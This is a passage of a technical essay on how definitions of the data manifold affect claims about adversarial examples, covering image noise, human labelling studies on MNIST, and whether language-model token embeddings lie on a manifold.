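Under the noise model, the image with the highest density near x is x itself. Its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of x + n, although a camera with this much noise would practically never produce x. Learned densities have a similar problem. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images with the highest density under diffusion models. The search found blurry or cartoon-like images with higher density than the models' ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons.

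Real photographs also differ greatly in likelihood. According to *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), sparse, simple scenes from ImageNet have high likelihoods and heavily textured ones have low likelihoods. A likelihood cut-off strict enough to exclude an attacked photograph of a clear sky could also exclude an untouched photograph of a forest. Comparing each image with its original avoids this problem, but a defender doesn't have the original.

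If the manifold is the range of a generator, x itself is usually off the manifold. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used reproduced images with an average error of 7.9, about 26 times the length of n or δ. Better training would reduce this error, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that even an autoencoder with no error on real images does not identify the manifold. Its encoder may leave some codes unused, and its decoder can turn those codes into unreal images. The autoencoder can also reproduce some unreal images exactly, so perfect reconstruction does not prove that an image is real.

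Sometimes no error-free autoencoder exists for a given code length. For example, images of a letter rotating through a full turn form a closed loop. Any continuous encoder with a one-number code gives two different angles the same code, and the decoder can't reproduce both. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a theorem that a code of 2k + 1 numbers is always long enough for a k-dimensional manifold, but the decoder then accepts many codes that the encoder never assigns to the data.

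Defining the manifold by what people recognize has the opposite problem, because no imperceptible change can take an image off it. This definition is also ambiguous. *Recomposed realities* (2025) contrasts two meanings of "natural image": any photograph taken with a regular camera, and any image with the kind of statistics to which human vision has adapted. A line drawing of a cat is easy to recognize but isn't a photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* mixes the two meanings when it compares networks with people.

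### Noise, lenses and compression

The full-support objection is that sensor noise makes every image possible, so strictly speaking no image lies off the manifold. This undermines the claim by Stutz and colleagues that regular adversarial examples have zero probability. They base the claim on EMNIST where, unlike in photographs, some background pixels have the same value in every image, so any change to those pixels produces an impossible image.

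*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) avoids the objection by defining the manifold before adding noise. In its model, a noise-free source produces images on a union of class manifolds, and noise then spreads the density over the whole space. "Off the manifold" means away from these manifolds, even if the noisy density is nonzero there. This definition works for FONTS, where the source is a program. For photographs, someone has to decide whether features such as film grain and motion blur belong to the source or are noise, and the answer is not obvious.

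Kindermans and Staats say it is so hard to tell whether a photograph is on the manifold partly because different lenses corrupt images in different ways and compression adds artefacts. If compression changes each value of x by 0.018, or about 4.6 brightness levels, the compressed copy is 1.0 away from x, more than three times as far as the adversarial example. If compressed copies count as real images, the manifold has an edge wider than the perturbation, at least in the directions that compression affects. If they don't, many photographs in ordinary collections are off the manifold.

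### Closeness at a stated scale

The usual reply is that the data need only lie near a manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) states the hypothesis this way and cites one of the clearest examples, a study of 3 × 3 image patches. Each patch has nine pixel values, but the patches lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface, the Klein bottle. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as a claim about compression, namely that the average distance between the data and some manifold is below a chosen threshold. This average can be small even when some of the data are far from the manifold. If 99% of images are 0.1 from the manifold and 1% are 20 away, the average is only about 0.3.

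For a single image, the natural version is to call it off the manifold at scale τ if its distance from the manifold is more than τ. To be useful, τ has to be larger than the distance of most real images and smaller than the distance of the adversarial ones. Whether such a value exists depends on the dataset and the attack:

- On EMNIST, the background has no noise, and an attack with an L∞ limit of 0.3 can move an image by up to 8.4. Many values of τ would work.
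- On CIFAR-10, an attack with a limit of 8/255 can move an image by up to 1.7. This is well above the assumed sensor noise of 0.3, but not far above the compression error of 1.0.
- For the smallest perturbations that fool a CIFAR-10 network, at about 0.3, no value of τ separates the attack from the noise.

The reply therefore rescues the claim for attacks with a generous limit on clean images, but not for the smallest attacks on photographs.

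There is better evidence on whether a noisy manifold is still meaningful. Stanczuk and colleagues spread points evenly over a 25-dimensional unit sphere in a 100-dimensional space and added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. Their diffusion method found the right dimension when the noise was small but not when it was large, and they say that intrinsic dimension makes no sense with that much noise. For instance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate would move a typical point about 0.87 off this sphere, which is almost its radius.

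*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) proves that its method for judging a classifier's answers learns at a rate that depends only on the manifold's dimension k, even with noise in all D dimensions. The proof assumes that a share η of the points is pure noise and the rest lie exactly on the manifold. Such outliers are easy to ignore, because a small ball of radius r around a point on the manifold contains a share of the noise proportional to rᴰ but a share of the real data proportional to rᵏ. Sensor noise affects every image, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite results that allow the data to concentrate around a manifold instead of lying exactly on it. In those results, the difficulty of learning the distribution still depends on the intrinsic dimension. They conclude that assuming an exact manifold is useful even if it is "slightly off".

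None of this establishes the shape of the manifold of photographs at a scale of 0.3. Neighbouring photographs are much further apart than 0.3, so the data contain little direct evidence about the manifold's shape at that scale.

### Who decides the true label

An adversarial example must keep its true label, so the true label has to be defined away from the data. Stutz and colleagues define it using the probability of each label under the data distribution, which is undefined off a noise-free manifold. Kindermans and Staats likewise say that the true boundary between their two classes of curves is not defined in pixel space.

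Sensor noise would fill this gap. If the noise is Gaussian, every image has a most probable label, essentially the label of the nearest class manifold. With σ = 0.0054, an image 0.30 from one class and 0.31 from another belongs to the nearer class with odds of about e¹⁰⁴ to one. But people don't label images by this rule. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

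They instead let people decide. Their labelling oracle assigns every possible input a class, or a "garbage class" if nobody could label it. They stress that people can label many images that the data distribution never produces. In practice, the oracle is a group of people, and in their study the evaluators reached no consensus on some images.

When people decide the true label, a classifier can fail in a second way, by keeping its output the same when a perturbation changes that label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. A classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to ordinary adversarial examples, but every perturbation that changes the true label produces an invariance-based one. A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier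 that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. It ignores most small changes, but if strokes just below the threshold turn a 1 into a 4, a person can see the 4 while the classifier still receives a 1.

These failures can also occur when both the original and the perturbed point are on the manifold. Jacobsen and colleagues used the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that computes a point's length from all but ten of its coordinates. A typical point on the inner sphere can reach the outer sphere by moving about 0.70 along the ten omitted coordinates. Its true label changes, but the classifier still labels it "inner". A point on the outer sphere can instead stay on that sphere while shifting some of its length into the omitted coordinates. If the classifier's threshold is midway between the spheres, at 1.15, a move of about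 0.44 is enough for it to classify the point as "inner", although the true label is unchanged. An on-manifold attack can therefore either change the true label or preserve it.

### Robust networks that miss real changes

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changed the digit, within a fixed limit, to look more like that image. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled both changed and unchanged digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

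| Change to the digit | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels, any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST does not guarantee that an image keeps its label. On the images that people relabelled at this limit, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time and an adversarially trained network 0% of the time. These figures come from only about twenty images, but networks trained against larger perturbations also agreed less with people on these tests.

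They also tested a network proven to keep the same answer on 87% of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. If those digits are typical, at least 75% of test images have both a guaranteed constant answer and a nearby version that people would label differently, so the network must mislabel at least one of the two versions.

Such a network can still do well on the test set because MNIST is narrower than the set of digits that people can read. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of them might not include the altered digits. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in MNIST but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attacker to change, but it doesn't determine whether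 a digit is an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did.

If a distance measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every other image, by finding the nearest example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

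### Findings that depend on the definition

Several of the main findings hold however the manifold is defined, because they rely only on pixels, distances and accuracies. Small adversarial perturbations fool ordinary networks, while random noise of the same length mostly does not. For many networks, the error rate on noisy images predicts the distance to the nearest error. Adding a grey border to MNIST images makes networks trained on them easier to fool. A new network trained on relabelled perturbed images can learn to classify clean ones.

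Whether regular adversarial examples leave the manifold depends on how the manifold is defined. They leave it in FONTS and Squiggles, where a program defines the manifold. For photographs, the claim that they leave it is plausible if the manifold is the set of noise-free images. The claim cannot be true if the manifold is the support of recorded images, and it is false for imperceptible changes if the manifold is the set of images that people recognize.

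The argument that on-manifold errors are generalization errors holds if the manifold is defined as the support of the data distribution. If the data include sensor noise, the argument also applies to regular adversarial examples, because a small region around the perturbed image x + δ has positive probability. These examples are then generalization errors in principle, but they would never appear in a test set. The argument fails if the manifold is defined as a generator's range or the set of recognizable images, since either can include images that the data distribution never produces.

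The definition also determines whether off-manifold directions contain information about the class. In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, the data do not vary in off-manifold directions, so those directions can't help tell the data apart. Haldar and colleagues define off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, so the presence of a beak is an off-manifold feature that distinguishes birds from insects.

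### Text

Digital photographs are, strictly speaking, discrete, because each pixel value has only 256 possible levels. The possible images therefore form a finite grid, which has dimension zero. Researchers can usually ignore this because neighbouring levels differ by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text has no such fine grid, since no series of tiny steps leads from "good" to "bad". Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues exclude distributions over isolated points from their manifold setting and treat models of discrete data separately.

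One can recover a geometry from the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens, which are words or parts of words. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these vectors lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance r. On a k-dimensional manifold, plotting this count against r on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope k. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold with low curvature. They also tested for a looser structure, a fiber bundle, in which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. A long ribbon behaves like this because it is two-dimensional up close and looks like a line from further away.

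Robinson and colleagues tested four models: GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. All four failed the manifold test at many tokens, and all but Pythia also failed the fiber bundle test. The irregular tokens were often word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens but different irregular ones, so the irregularities depend on training as well as language. Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses.

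They also argue that longer prompts can't permanently remove the irregularities. Their proof uses a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be one too. This is false for arbitrary spaces. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing found a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is. Such spaces are unusual, so the conclusion may still hold for token vectors, but the proof needs a narrower lemma.

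A more basic limitation is that these results concern only single tokens. Random strings and newspaper articles draw on the same token vectors, so even a perfect manifold of tokens would not distinguish nonsense from prose. The counterpart of the data manifold would have to be a set of whole texts.

The obvious way to define that set is by probability, which raises the same problems as it does for images. A standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so its support includes all nonsense. A cut-off on total probability would penalize length. Five nonsense tokens with a probability of 1/1,000 each have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is higher than the 10⁻²⁰ for 20 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but a short nonsensical passage can then go unnoticed within a long ordinary one.

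A small change is even less likely to preserve the label in text than in images, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kaushik and others in which people changed a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. The edited documents are ordinary, fluent text, and a classifier that still assigns them the old label makes the same kind of mistake as an MNIST network that still outputs 3 after someone has changed 20 pixels to turn the digit into a 5.
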